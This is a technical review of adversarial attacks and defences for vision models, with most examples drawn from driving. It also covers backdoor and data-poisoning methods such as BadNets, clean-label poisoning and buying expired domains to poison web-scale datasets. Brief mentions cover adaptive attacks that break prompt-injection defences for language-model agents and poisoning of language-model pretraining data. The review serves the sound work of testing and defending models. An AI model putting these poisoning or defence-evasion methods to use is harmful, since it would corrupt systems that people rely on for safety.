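They used this measure to test patches on seven driving datasets. To make the task realistic, they let the attacker train a patch on only one detector, using photographs about 600 pixels across. The driving images were at least 1,200 pixels wide, and people took up a smaller share of them. In half of the training cases, the team padded the photographs with empty space so that people took up less of the picture. The patches also had to reduce both the detector's confidence and the overlap between its boxes and the real person. Patches trained on the YOLO v2 detector hid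 at least one person in 38% of the images in the KITTI dataset and 59% of those in bdd100k, compared with 29% and 47% for the best earlier method.

Cao and colleagues describe their criterion as the most stringent, but it is stricter only about each person. It is more lenient about each image, because hiding one person in a crowd counts as a success. With patches trained on YOLO v3, the KITTI result was 45% by the new measure and 41% by the conventional share of people missed, so testers should report both. The paper also assumes that a car would hit a person its detector missed. A single image can't establish that, because the car might detect the person a moment later or with another sensor. The team also pasted the patches onto the images digitally, so a camera never had to photograph them.

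### Attacks on steering models

Some driving models compute a steering angle directly from the camera image instead of producing boxes and labels. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, attacked three of these models on 5,614 test frames from a real road. The models give the angle as a number between −1 and 1 rather than a class, so the team counted an attack as successful if it moved the angle by more than 0.3. The models' typical error was about 0.1, and the team's drawings of the predicted path show the car clearly turning the wrong way at 0.3.

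The team compared an iterated version of FGSM with two other approaches. One searches for a small change by optimisation, and the other trains a separate network, called a generator, to produce the change. Both have a "universal" version, which finds one pattern that works on every frame. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the models.

| Attack | Built on the target model | Built on a different model |
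|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 16.2% to 59.2% | Not tested |
| Optimised, one change per frame | 91.2% to 99.3% | Not tested |
| Optimised, universal | 99.9% to 100% | 0.5% to 30.0% |
| Generator, one change per frame | 98.0% to 100% | 0.1% to 2.5% |
| Generator, universal | 96.3% to 99.8% | 0.7% to 8.4% |

Iterated FGSM looks weak here partly because the team set its ε to 0.01, while the generator attack could change pixels by up to 0.3, so the ranking of the methods is unreliable. The gap between the two columns is more informative because it compares each attack with itself. On average, only about 4% of attacks worked on a different model.

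Deng and colleagues note that this contradicts the usual finding that adversarial examples transfer well between classifiers, and suggest that steering models may differ from one another more than classifiers do. Their definition of success could also partly explain the result. A classifier's answer can flip after a tiny shift near a boundary, but here a transferred attack that moves the angle by 0.2 counts as a failure. In one of their examples, iterated FGSM moved the angle from −0.04 to 0.03 and failed, while the optimised attack moved it to 0.27 and only just succeeded. A lower threshold would have raised the transfer rates, perhaps by a lot.

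The experiment also assumes that malware in the car edits each image before the model receives it. Such an attacker could replace the camera feed instead, but Deng and colleagues argue that a driver would notice this on the car's display and wouldn't notice a small adversarial change. Their argument is reasonable when someone is watching the display.

A single frame also can't show where the car would go. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue that tests of perception alone, or of digital images alone, rarely reveal the weaknesses of a whole system, because perception feeds into planning and control, where an error can grow or disappear. The next frame may correct a wrong steering angle, but a universal pattern could push the car the same way in every frame.

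### A protocol for a sound ART test

The following procedure avoids the main problems of the Infosys study. It draws on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following any such list mechanically.

1. Write down the threat model before running anything. For example, the attacker has the model's parameters, wants any wrong answer and can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.
2. Choose test images that the model has never seen, and publish the list. If they come from video, take them from different journeys, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. For a margin of error of five percentage points at a success rate near 50%, the test needs about 385 images.
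3. Measure performance on the unaltered images. With a classifier, attack only those it gets right. With a detector, record average precision on the images that will be attacked.
4. Define success. For a detector, report average precision, the share of objects missed and the share of nearby people with no box touching them, all at a fixed confidence threshold.
5. Add random noise with the same budget and measure again. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image for a thorough check, but even one shows roughly what noise alone does.
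6. Run PGD with several random starts and a step well below the budget, then double the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the search hadn't finished. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes many object detectors, shows the whole curve by plotting average precision at up to 20 steps.
7. Repeat the attack with several budgets. Success should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%. If it doesn't, the attack or the set-up probably has a fault.
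8. Add an attack that works differently. BIM doesn't count, because it's nearly the same as PGD. For a classifier, use SimBA or HopSkipJump. If either beats PGD on many images, the model's gradients are probably misleading the attack. Both attacks expect a classifier, so for a detector, build a transfer attack on another detector instead.
9. Save the altered images as ordinary image files and test those. An average change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level, so rounding may erase much of it.
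10. Publish the result for each image, along with confidence intervals, the ART version, every setting and the code.

A short program implements the noise control, the range of budgets and the rounding for an image classifier. It continues the earlier example and reuses its *classifier*, *x_test* and *y_test*.

```python
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
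right = np.argmax(classifier.predict(x_test), axis=1) == y_test
x, y = x_test[right], y_test[right]

for levels in (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32):
    eps = levels / 255
    noise = rng.choice([-eps, eps], size=x.shape)
    x_noise = np.clip(x + noise, 0, 1).astype(np.float32)

    attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
        estimator=classifier, eps=eps, eps_step=eps / 4,
        max_iter=40, num_random_init=5)
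    x_adv = np.round(attack.generate(x=x) * 255) / 255

    for name, images in (("noise", x_noise), ("PGD", x_adv)):
        wrong = np.argmax(classifier.predict(images), axis=1) != y
        print(levels, name, wrong.sum(), "of", len(y))
```

The program prints the number of errors caused by noise and by PGD at each budget. If PGD causes 90 errors in 400 images and noise causes 85, the model is fragile even to noise and the attack adds little. If noise causes only 5, nearly all the PGD errors come from the direction of the change. A second run with *max_iter* set to 80 shows whether 40 steps were enough.

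## Tests of defences and why fixed attacks mislead

### Filters on the X-rays

After attacking the X-ray classifier, Ahmed and colleagues tried to restore its accuracy by filtering the adversarial X-rays. They applied seven filters, one at a time, and counted how many X-rays the classifier then labelled correctly. Filtering takes little computation and doesn't require retraining the classifier.

Median filtering replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. Gaussian blur and Gaussian smoothing use an average whose weights fall with distance along a bell curve. Bilateral filtering also gives less weight to neighbours of very different brightness, so it averages within a bone but not across its edge.

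Total variation denoising produces an image that is close to the original but has a smaller sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels that alternates between 0.50 and 0.52 has many such differences, which the method flattens. An edge from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 to the sum whether it is sharp or gradual, so blurring it would not reduce the sum. Feature squeezing rounds each pixel to one of a few levels.

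Only five of the seven filters are distinct, because ART's spatial smoothing is itself a median filter and the two Gaussian filters are the same operation from different software libraries. The table gives the percentage of adversarial X-rays that each filter restored to the correct label.

| Filter | Mean | Pixel | Carlini-Wagner | SimBA | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
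| Total variation | 42.7 | 90 | 83 | 36 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| Median | 35.7 | 98 | 71 | 34 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Spatial smoothing | 33.8 | 98 | 70 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Gaussian blur | 30.3 | 97 | 58 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 29.8 | 92 | 57 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Bilateral | 28.0 | 52 | 49 | 6 | 34 | 19 | 8 |
| Feature squeezing | 14.0 | 18 | 24 | 17 | 13 | 8 | 4 |

The means are a poor guide because attackers choose their method. An attacker facing median filtering would use BIM or FGSM, and the filter would restore 1% of the images instead of the mean of 35.7%.

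The gap between 98% and 1% comes from how the filter works. If one pixel in a black area turns white, the median of the nine pixels around it is still black, so the speck disappears. FGSM moves all nine pixels up or down by 0.03. On an even background their median is then also 0.03 too high or too low, so the filter removes nothing. In the Infosys test, median filtering moved the FGSM images further from the originals, raising the average difference per pixel value from 0.017 to 0.021, presumably because it also removed real detail.

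Ahmed and colleagues don't report how the filters affect unaltered X-rays, but the pixel attack is a rough guide because its images are almost identical to the originals. A filter that restores 98% of them probably does little harm to clean images. Bilateral filtering restored only 52% and feature squeezing 18%, so these two may well ruin many clean X-rays. After feature squeezing, the images differed from the originals by an average of 0.21 to 0.25. Either it reduced them to four shades of grey or fewer, or a scaling mistake spoiled them.

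DeepFool is again the exception. In the median filter test, its changes averaged 0.0018, about the same as Carlini-Wagner's 0.0019, and both attacks try to stop just past the decision boundary. Yet the filter restored 9% of the DeepFool images and 71% of the Carlini-Wagner images, and the study doesn't explain why. The average size of each attack's changes also varies between tests, so the team probably used different images for different filters. That makes the ranking of filters with similar scores unreliable.

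On the street scenes, preprocessing restored the detector's original predictions in fewer than 1% of cases. The attack on these images changed each pixel value by up to 0.1, more than three times FGSM's limit on the X-rays.

### What the distillation result measured

Ahmed and colleagues got their best result, a mean accuracy of 71% across six attacks, from defensive distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a "teacher" network. The student correctly labelled 94% of the images from SimBA, 90% from Carlini-Wagner, 79% from BIM, 62% from the pixel attack, 57% from FGSM and 46% from DeepFool.

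But the team tested the student on images computed on the original classifier and never attacked the student directly. The 71% therefore means that about 29% of the attacks transferred from one network to the other, and almost any second network would resist some of them.

The student may not have been a proper test of the method either. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed training both networks at a high "temperature" T, which means dividing the logits by T before the softmax. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's documentation page *art.defences.transformer.evasion* lists settings for the classifier, the batch size and the number of training rounds, but none for temperature. Unless the team built a temperature into the networks, the student was just a copy trained on 100 X-rays. The study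 doesn't state whether the team had attacked those same X-rays, or how accurate the student was on clean ones.

The original defence had looked very strong. Papernot and colleagues reported that it cut an attack's success from 95% to under 0.5% on one network and reduced the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. A network trained with its logits divided by a temperature of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In use, the temperature returns to 1 but the logits stay large, so the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this problem by using logits.

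In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked a distilled network that classified handwritten digits. An earlier attack, which alters a few pixels, had made the network give a chosen wrong answer 0.45% of the time. They modified this attack by dividing the logits by the training temperature, which restored usable gradients, and by making two smaller changes. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images. Carlini and Wagner caution that they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but there was no sign that distillation had made the model safer.

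*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by the same two researchers, introduced the Carlini-Wagner attacks, which succeeded every time against distillation on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. For an average target class, distillation raised the L2 change needed on the photographs from 0.33 to 0.60. The paper calls this benefit almost nil, which slightly understates a near doubling. Still, a change of 0.60 spread over a CIFAR-10 image is only about three levels per colour value on a 0–255 scale.

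The paper also tested the effect of temperature. In the original work, raising it from 1 to 100 had cut attack success from 91% to 0.5%. Against the new L2 attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change needed, so raising it had stopped the older attack without making the networks harder to fool.

In another of its experiments, the researchers built adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on a distilled one, as Ahmed's team did, but with a larger confidence margin κ. At κ = 40, all of the examples transferred. Ahmed and colleagues left κ at 0, the setting at which examples are least likely to transfer, so the student's 90% against Carlini-Wagner is weak evidence of robustness. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposes a revised version of the defence and accepts that attackers can evade the original.

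### Gradient masking

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless without moving the decision boundary further from the input. For example, multiplying the weights and bias of the three-input model used earlier by 100 raises its score from 0.4 to 40, which is enough to defeat FGSM. But the boundary is still 0.107 away, and an attack that uses the score instead of the probability can find it.

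*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference. All nine were said to resist attackers with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper identifies three ways gradients become masked and develops a technique to overcome each. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes these three ways.

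| Problem | Typical cause | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding, which has no useful slope | Run the real defence to get the prediction, but compute the gradient through a smooth substitute |
| Random gradients | Random noise or resizing before each prediction | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long chain of network evaluations, each using the last one's output | Rewrite the problem so that the gradient needn't pass through the chain |

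A defence that masks gradients often gives odd results when tested. A single-step attack may beat a repeated one, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one. Random noise may find errors that a gradient attack misses, a larger budget may not help, and an attack with no limit on its changes may still fail on some images. Researchers began to use these five signs as a checklist and to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the signs don't cover every case of gradient masking. The checklist can therefore help identify a bad defence, but passing it doesn't prove that a defence is sound.

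### Adaptive attacks

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Most researchers accepted this by 2020, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed that they often carried out such attacks badly. The team broke all 13 defences it chose from the field's leading conferences, although the developers of each had already tested it with an adaptive attack. No single strategy would have worked on all 13. The team concluded that testers can't automate adaptive attacks and have to tune them to each defence.

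Developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own defences, because they lose a publication if a test breaks the defence. But bad faith isn't needed to explain the 13 cases, since someone who believes in a defence may stop looking for an attack too soon.

ART makes it easy to run a basic adaptive test of a filter, because the user can attach the filter to the model's wrapper. The program below continues the earlier examples and compares a fixed attack, computed on the classifier alone, with an adaptive attack, computed on the classifier and filter together.

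```python
from art.defences.preprocessor import SpatialSmoothing

defended = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model,
    loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(3, 224, 224),
    nb_classes=1000,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
    preprocessing=(mean, std),
    preprocessing_defences=SpatialSmoothing(
        window_size=3, channels_first=True),
)

def accuracy(images):
    return np.mean(np.argmax(defended.predict(images), axis=1) == y)

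print("clean", accuracy(x))
for name, target in (("fixed", classifier), ("adaptive", defended)):
    attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
        estimator=target, eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255,
        max_iter=40, num_random_init=5)
    print(name, accuracy(attack.generate(x=x)))
```

If accuracy is 60% under the fixed attack and 5% under the adaptive one, the filter protects only against attackers who don't know about it. If the adaptive attack lowers accuracy less than the fixed one, ART's default gradient for filters may be the cause, because it is only a crude approximation.

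### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better than any other practical defence. Madry and colleagues framed it in 2017 as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the attacker's change, L for the loss and E for the average over the training data. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image within the budget, and the outer part finds the parameters that keep the resulting loss low. Training alternates between the two:

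1. Take a batch of training images and attack each one with PGD, using the current parameters.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.
4. Discard the attacked images and start again with a new batch, because the adjusted model has different weaknesses.

In the three-input example, the worst change within a budget of 0.1 gives the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) and a score of −0.2. One training step at a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights from (2, −3, 1) to about (2.11, −2.86, 1.06) and the bias from 0.30 to 0.57. The original input now scores 0.80, and the worst change lowers that only to 0.20, so the attack fails. However, most of the improvement comes from the higher bias, which pushes every input's score towards class 1. Training on examples of both classes corrects this, but requiring a margin around every example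 leaves fewer ways to separate the difficult ones.

The method is expensive. With a ten-step attack, each adjustment of the parameters requires 11 gradient computations instead of one.

It also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with normally trained ones. The models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The gaps are averages in percentage points.

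| Test and budget | Average clean accuracy of robust models | Gap to a normally trained model of the same or similar design | Gap to the best normally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 |

Comparing a robust model with a normally trained model of similar design is the better way to measure how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best normally trained models also have better designs. But about half of these comparisons use a related network instead of the same one. Many of the robust models were also trained on millions of extra images, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

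### The current record

In early April 2026, the best reliable result for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench was a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. The leaderboard's normally trained model scored 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. The Madry team's 2017 model scored 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under attack. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the highest robust accuracy was 42.66%, with 75.22% accuracy on clean images.

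The best model for small photographs still misclassifies about a quarter of them after changes that people can hardly see. It also needed 300 million synthetic training images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

RobustBench also gives good evidence that a standard set of attacks isn't enough. Some entries add a new component to an existing robust model. The leaderboard lists their AutoAttack score next to their lowest accuracy under any known attack.

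| Added component | Test | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first model | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal features, and attackers bypassed it by computing the gradient through a smooth substitute. For the neural ODE block, they added a transfer attack from the underlying model. All four components had seemed to help, but under the improved attacks each model did slightly worse with its component than without it. The correction is easy to miss, and Bunzel's July 2026 paper still names MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%.

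### Scale and budget

Larger models and more training data do improve robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented in 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues trained image transformers on a mixture of real and synthetic images. Their starting model reached a robust accuracy of 71.31% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A larger model reached 72.17%, and training the original for three times as long gave 72.52%. A larger model trained for five times as long reached 74.97%, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. Synthetic images had an even larger effect. In a separate test with PGD, robust accuracy was 57% without them and 74% when they made up nine tenths of the data.

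The 74.97% would be a record, but it is the team's own measurement, and the model wasn't on the leaderboard in April 2026. After the MeanSparse corrections, it makes sense to wait for outsiders to attack the model before accepting the figure.

All these scores apply to one perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller network trained with ten-step PGD had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. The Infosys attacks on street scenes allowed 25.5/255, so a good leaderboard score would be weak evidence of robustness to them. Scores also depend on the norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms for ten robust models, though its leaderboard table leaves out the models that led RobustBench.

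### Can software do the attacking?

Most defences will never get a proper test if people have to design each adaptive attack by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether an agent built on a language model could design the attacks instead. The agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as clean exercises but only 9 of 51 in real research code, which shows that untidy code can protect a weak defence from scrutiny. The second figure is probably out of date, because language models have become much better at programming since March 2025.

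*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that automated attacks became the norm for images because simple gradient methods break image defences far better than any person could by hand. With language models, however, expert humans still outperformed automated methods when the paper appeared. Adaptive testing matters just as much for these models. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defences and broke all of them.

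### Detectors and system-level measures

A defender can try to detect and reject adversarial inputs instead of making the model robust to them. *Attack as Defense* (2021) proposes a detector that relies on the fact that many attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where a second attack can easily change the model's answer again. The detector attacks each incoming input and flags those for which the answer changes too easily.

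An attacker who knows this can aim for a larger confidence margin. In the three-input example, the unaltered input is 0.107 from the boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 1 moves it to 0.27 beyond the boundary, so the attacked input would look safer than the clean one. The paper acknowledges this weakness but says a second detector could look for such changes because they are larger. That is reasonable, but testing it would require attacking both detectors together. False alarms are a further problem in a car. At 30 frames per second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of frames raises 18 false alarms a minute.

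Changes to the surrounding system can also make attacks harder, even if the model is as fragile as before. A service that returns only a label rules out SimBA. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would make HopSkipJump's default run in ART take more than three weeks. But an attacker can stop the run early, open several accounts or use a transfer attack instead.

A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a car's camera doesn't change the distance that a radar or laser scanner measures. A second sensor therefore helps if the software gives it enough weight, but neither radar nor a laser scanner can read the number on a speed limit sign. Time can also help, since a car sees a sign in many frames and some production cars remember a sign after detecting it. These arguments are plausible, but like any other defence, these measures need to be tested against an attacker who knows about them, including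 the extra sensor or the query limit.

### What a defence claim must report

The earlier protocol for ART tests applies to defences too. A claim that a defence works should also include:

- A threat model in which the attacker knows the defence.
- Clean accuracy with and without the defence, on the same images. If the defence involves retraining, the comparison should be with the same network trained normally.
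- An attack on the complete defended system, with an account of how it handles steps that are random or have no useful gradient.
- A transfer attack from an undefended model with a large confidence margin. The paper that introduced the Carlini-Wagner attacks recommends such a transfer test for every new defence.
- The robust accuracy of the model underneath, if the defence is an addition to an existing robust model.
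- The extra time for training and for each prediction.
- The trained model, so that other people can attack it.
- The worst result for each image. An image should count as safe only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool 30% of the images and never the same ones, the average accuracy is 70%, but an attacker who can try both leaves the model with 40%.

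## Experiments that corrupt training data

An attacker who poisons a model's training data usually has one of three aims. One is to lower the model's accuracy on everything, which its developer will probably notice in ordinary testing. Another is to make the model misclassify one chosen input, such as a photograph of a particular person. The last is to plant a backdoor, so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants for any input that contains a particular trigger.

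### How wrong labels move a decision boundary

Suppose a classifier measures only how red a road sign is, on a scale of 0 to 10. Its training data has three speed limit signs, with values of 1, 2 and 3, and three stop signs, with values of 7, 8 and 9. The classifier computes the average of each class, 2 and 8, and assigns a new sign to the class with the nearer average, so the boundary is at 5. An attacker then adds some very red stop signs and labels them "speed limit".

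| Added with the label "speed limit" | Speed limit average | Boundary | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 | All six original signs are right |
| Two stop signs with a value of 9 | 4.8 | 6.4 | All six are still right, but a faded stop sign with a value of 6 becomes a speed limit |
| Six stop signs with a value of 9 | 6.7 | 7.3 | The original stop sign with a value of 7 is now wrong too |

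Two wrong labels are enough to misclassify the faded sign without affecting accuracy on the original data. With six, overall accuracy starts to fall.

A backdoor needs a second feature, in this case a sticker value that is 10 if the sign has a yellow sticker and 0 if it doesn't. Before the poisoning, the sticker makes no difference to the classification. The attacker adds one stop sign with a redness of 8 and a sticker, labelled "speed limit". This moves the speed limit average to a redness of 3.5 and a sticker value of 2.5. For signs without a sticker, the boundary is still at about 5.1, and the classifier gets all six original signs right. But a stop sign with a redness of 8 and a sticker is now 8.7 from the speed limit average and 10 from the stop average, so the classifier labels it a speed limit sign.

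For a chosen input x_t and a wrong class y_a, targeted poisoning is an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

choose P to minimise L(θ*, x_t, y_a), where θ* = argmin over θ of the sum of L(θ, x, y) over D ∪ P.

D is the clean data, P is the limited set of samples the attacker can add, L is the loss, and θ* is the parameters learned from D and P together. For a backdoor, the attacker minimises the average loss over many inputs with the trigger instead of the loss on one input. The redness example is easy to solve because training only requires computing two averages. With a deep network, the attacker would have to train a new network to test each candidate P. *MetaPoison* (2020) calls the exact problem intractable for such networks and uses an approximation.

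### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran the founding experiment on driving in *BadNets*. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if it does well on test images that the trainer has never seen. The experiment started with an object detector for US road signs and a dataset of 8,612 images, with signs grouped as stop, speed limit or warning. For each of three triggers, they pasted the trigger, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop signs, labelled these copies as speed limits and trained the detector on the enlarged dataset.

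| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limits | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not tested |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The poisoned models' average accuracy is close to the clean model's, so Gu and colleagues conclude that the models would pass a customer's test. But the bomb model was 12 points less accurate than the clean model on speed limit signs, and a customer who checked each class separately might have rejected it.

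In another version, the trigger made the model choose a wrong class at random. Its accuracy on signs with a yellow square fell to 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for a model trained on clean data. The clean model scored 90.0% on signs without the square, so covering part of a sign accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. The team took a model with the random-target backdoor and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

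Nearly all of these tests used triggers pasted onto stored images. In the one exception, the team stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near its office and photographed it, and the model labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence that the attack would work on a moving car. However, a backdoor has an advantage over an adversarial patch in physical conditions, because the attacker can choose a simple, conspicuous trigger and train the model to recognise it at many sizes. The attack then depends less on fine details that a camera might lose.

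The attacker in this experiment was also very powerful, because a malicious trainer can change the training procedure as well as the data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) repeated the sign attack on a different dataset but changed only the data. They could not plant the backdoor when poisoned images made up 10% or less of the speed limit class.

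### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looked through the BadNets training images would see stop signs labelled as speed limits. A clean-label attack avoids such wrong labels. In the usual method, called feature collision, the attacker slightly changes a picture of a dog so that a network's internal features for it resemble those for one particular picture of a cat. An honest person would still label the altered picture "dog". A model that learns to associate those features with dogs will then misclassify the picture of the cat.

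*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) found that one such image can be enough if the developer reuses an existing network's features and trains only the final part. When the whole network was trained, the attack needed about 50 images, which also contained a faint copy of the target. *MetaPoison* reports the first successful poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch, where the attacker can't know the starting weights.

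Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, points out that these attacks don't lower overall accuracy, so a normal accuracy test won't reveal them. But they are much more limited than a backdoor, because each one affects a specific input that the attacker has to know in advance.

### Simulating and detecting poison with ART

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) can add triggers to a local copy of a dataset and change the labels. The tester trains a model on the result, then measures its accuracy on clean inputs and the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class. ART offered poisoning detection before it offered poisoning attacks. Nicolae and colleagues list a poisoning filter in version 1.0.0 but no poisoning attacks. They also list an evaluator that compares the filter's results with a record of which samples are poisoned,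 which a tester has in a simulation.

That filter is activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues developed and released through ART. It looks for poisoned examples that form their own cluster among the model's internal outputs for a class, as in the example of the dotted 4s. The method trains the model on the untrusted data, collects these outputs and compresses them to about ten numbers per example, because distances between points are less informative in high dimensions. It then splits each class into two groups with k-means clustering, which assigns every example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples and repeats.

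Chen and colleagues tried three tests to decide whether either cluster contains poison. The simplest compares the sizes of the clusters, since a clean class should split fairly evenly and poison should form a small cluster. Another uses the silhouette score, which is high when examples are much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. The third, exclusionary reclassification, takes the most computation. It trains a new model without one of the clusters, then uses that model to classify the examples left out. The score is the number of examples given their original label divided by the number given the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests poison.

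| Class | Cluster sizes, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean | Reclassification score, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 | 85:15 / 53:47 | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| Handwritten 4 | 85:15 / 70:30 | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Speed limit signs | 85:15 / 63:37 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 71:29 / 55:45 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |

In these experiments, clustering put the poisoned samples in their own cluster more than 99% of the time. The tests that need less computation were less reliable. The poisoned warning signs had the same silhouette score as the clean ones, and their clusters were about as uneven in size as those of the clean handwritten 4s. Only reclassification distinguished poisoned from clean data in every case, and it requires training another model.

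The method also fails when the poison doesn't form a separate cluster. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports poor separation for subtle triggers, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined patterns that act like triggers in unpoisoned models and found that image sets with and without those patterns had overlapping silhouette scores. Clean-label poison is also a problem for reclassification, because a new model may well give an altered image of a dog its correct label, and the image would then be treated as clean.

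Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to evade the method without controlling how the developer trains the model, but they didn't test this. Given the record of defences against evasion, that argument deserves little weight until somebody tries an adaptive attack. In their tests, the poison also made up about 10% to 33% of a class. A language model's pretraining data has no classes for the method to divide, and the poison may be less than a millionth of the data.

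### How much data an attacker can reach

Poisoning experiments usually start with the poisoned data already in the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) instead measured how much of ten large image datasets an outsider could control. These datasets are lists of links, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's domain has expired, someone else can buy it and put a different picture at the same link.

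They found that controlling at least 0.01% of each dataset would cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which has 408 million captioned images, that is about 41,000 images. A budget of $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of face images.

The team bought some of these domains, returned error messages instead of images and recorded who requested them. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. To measure the effect, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images with text. The attacks made the model put a chosen image in a chosen wrong class 60% of the time. In a second test, they got a safety filter to flag a harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

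This evidence is unusually strong because it shows both how poisoned data could get into a training set and what effect it would have, though the team kept the poison on its own computers. The team found no sign that anyone had used the attack on the two datasets it checked. Publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image is a simple defence that lets users detect a replacement. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, but three newer ones were released without hashes.

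### The 250-document study

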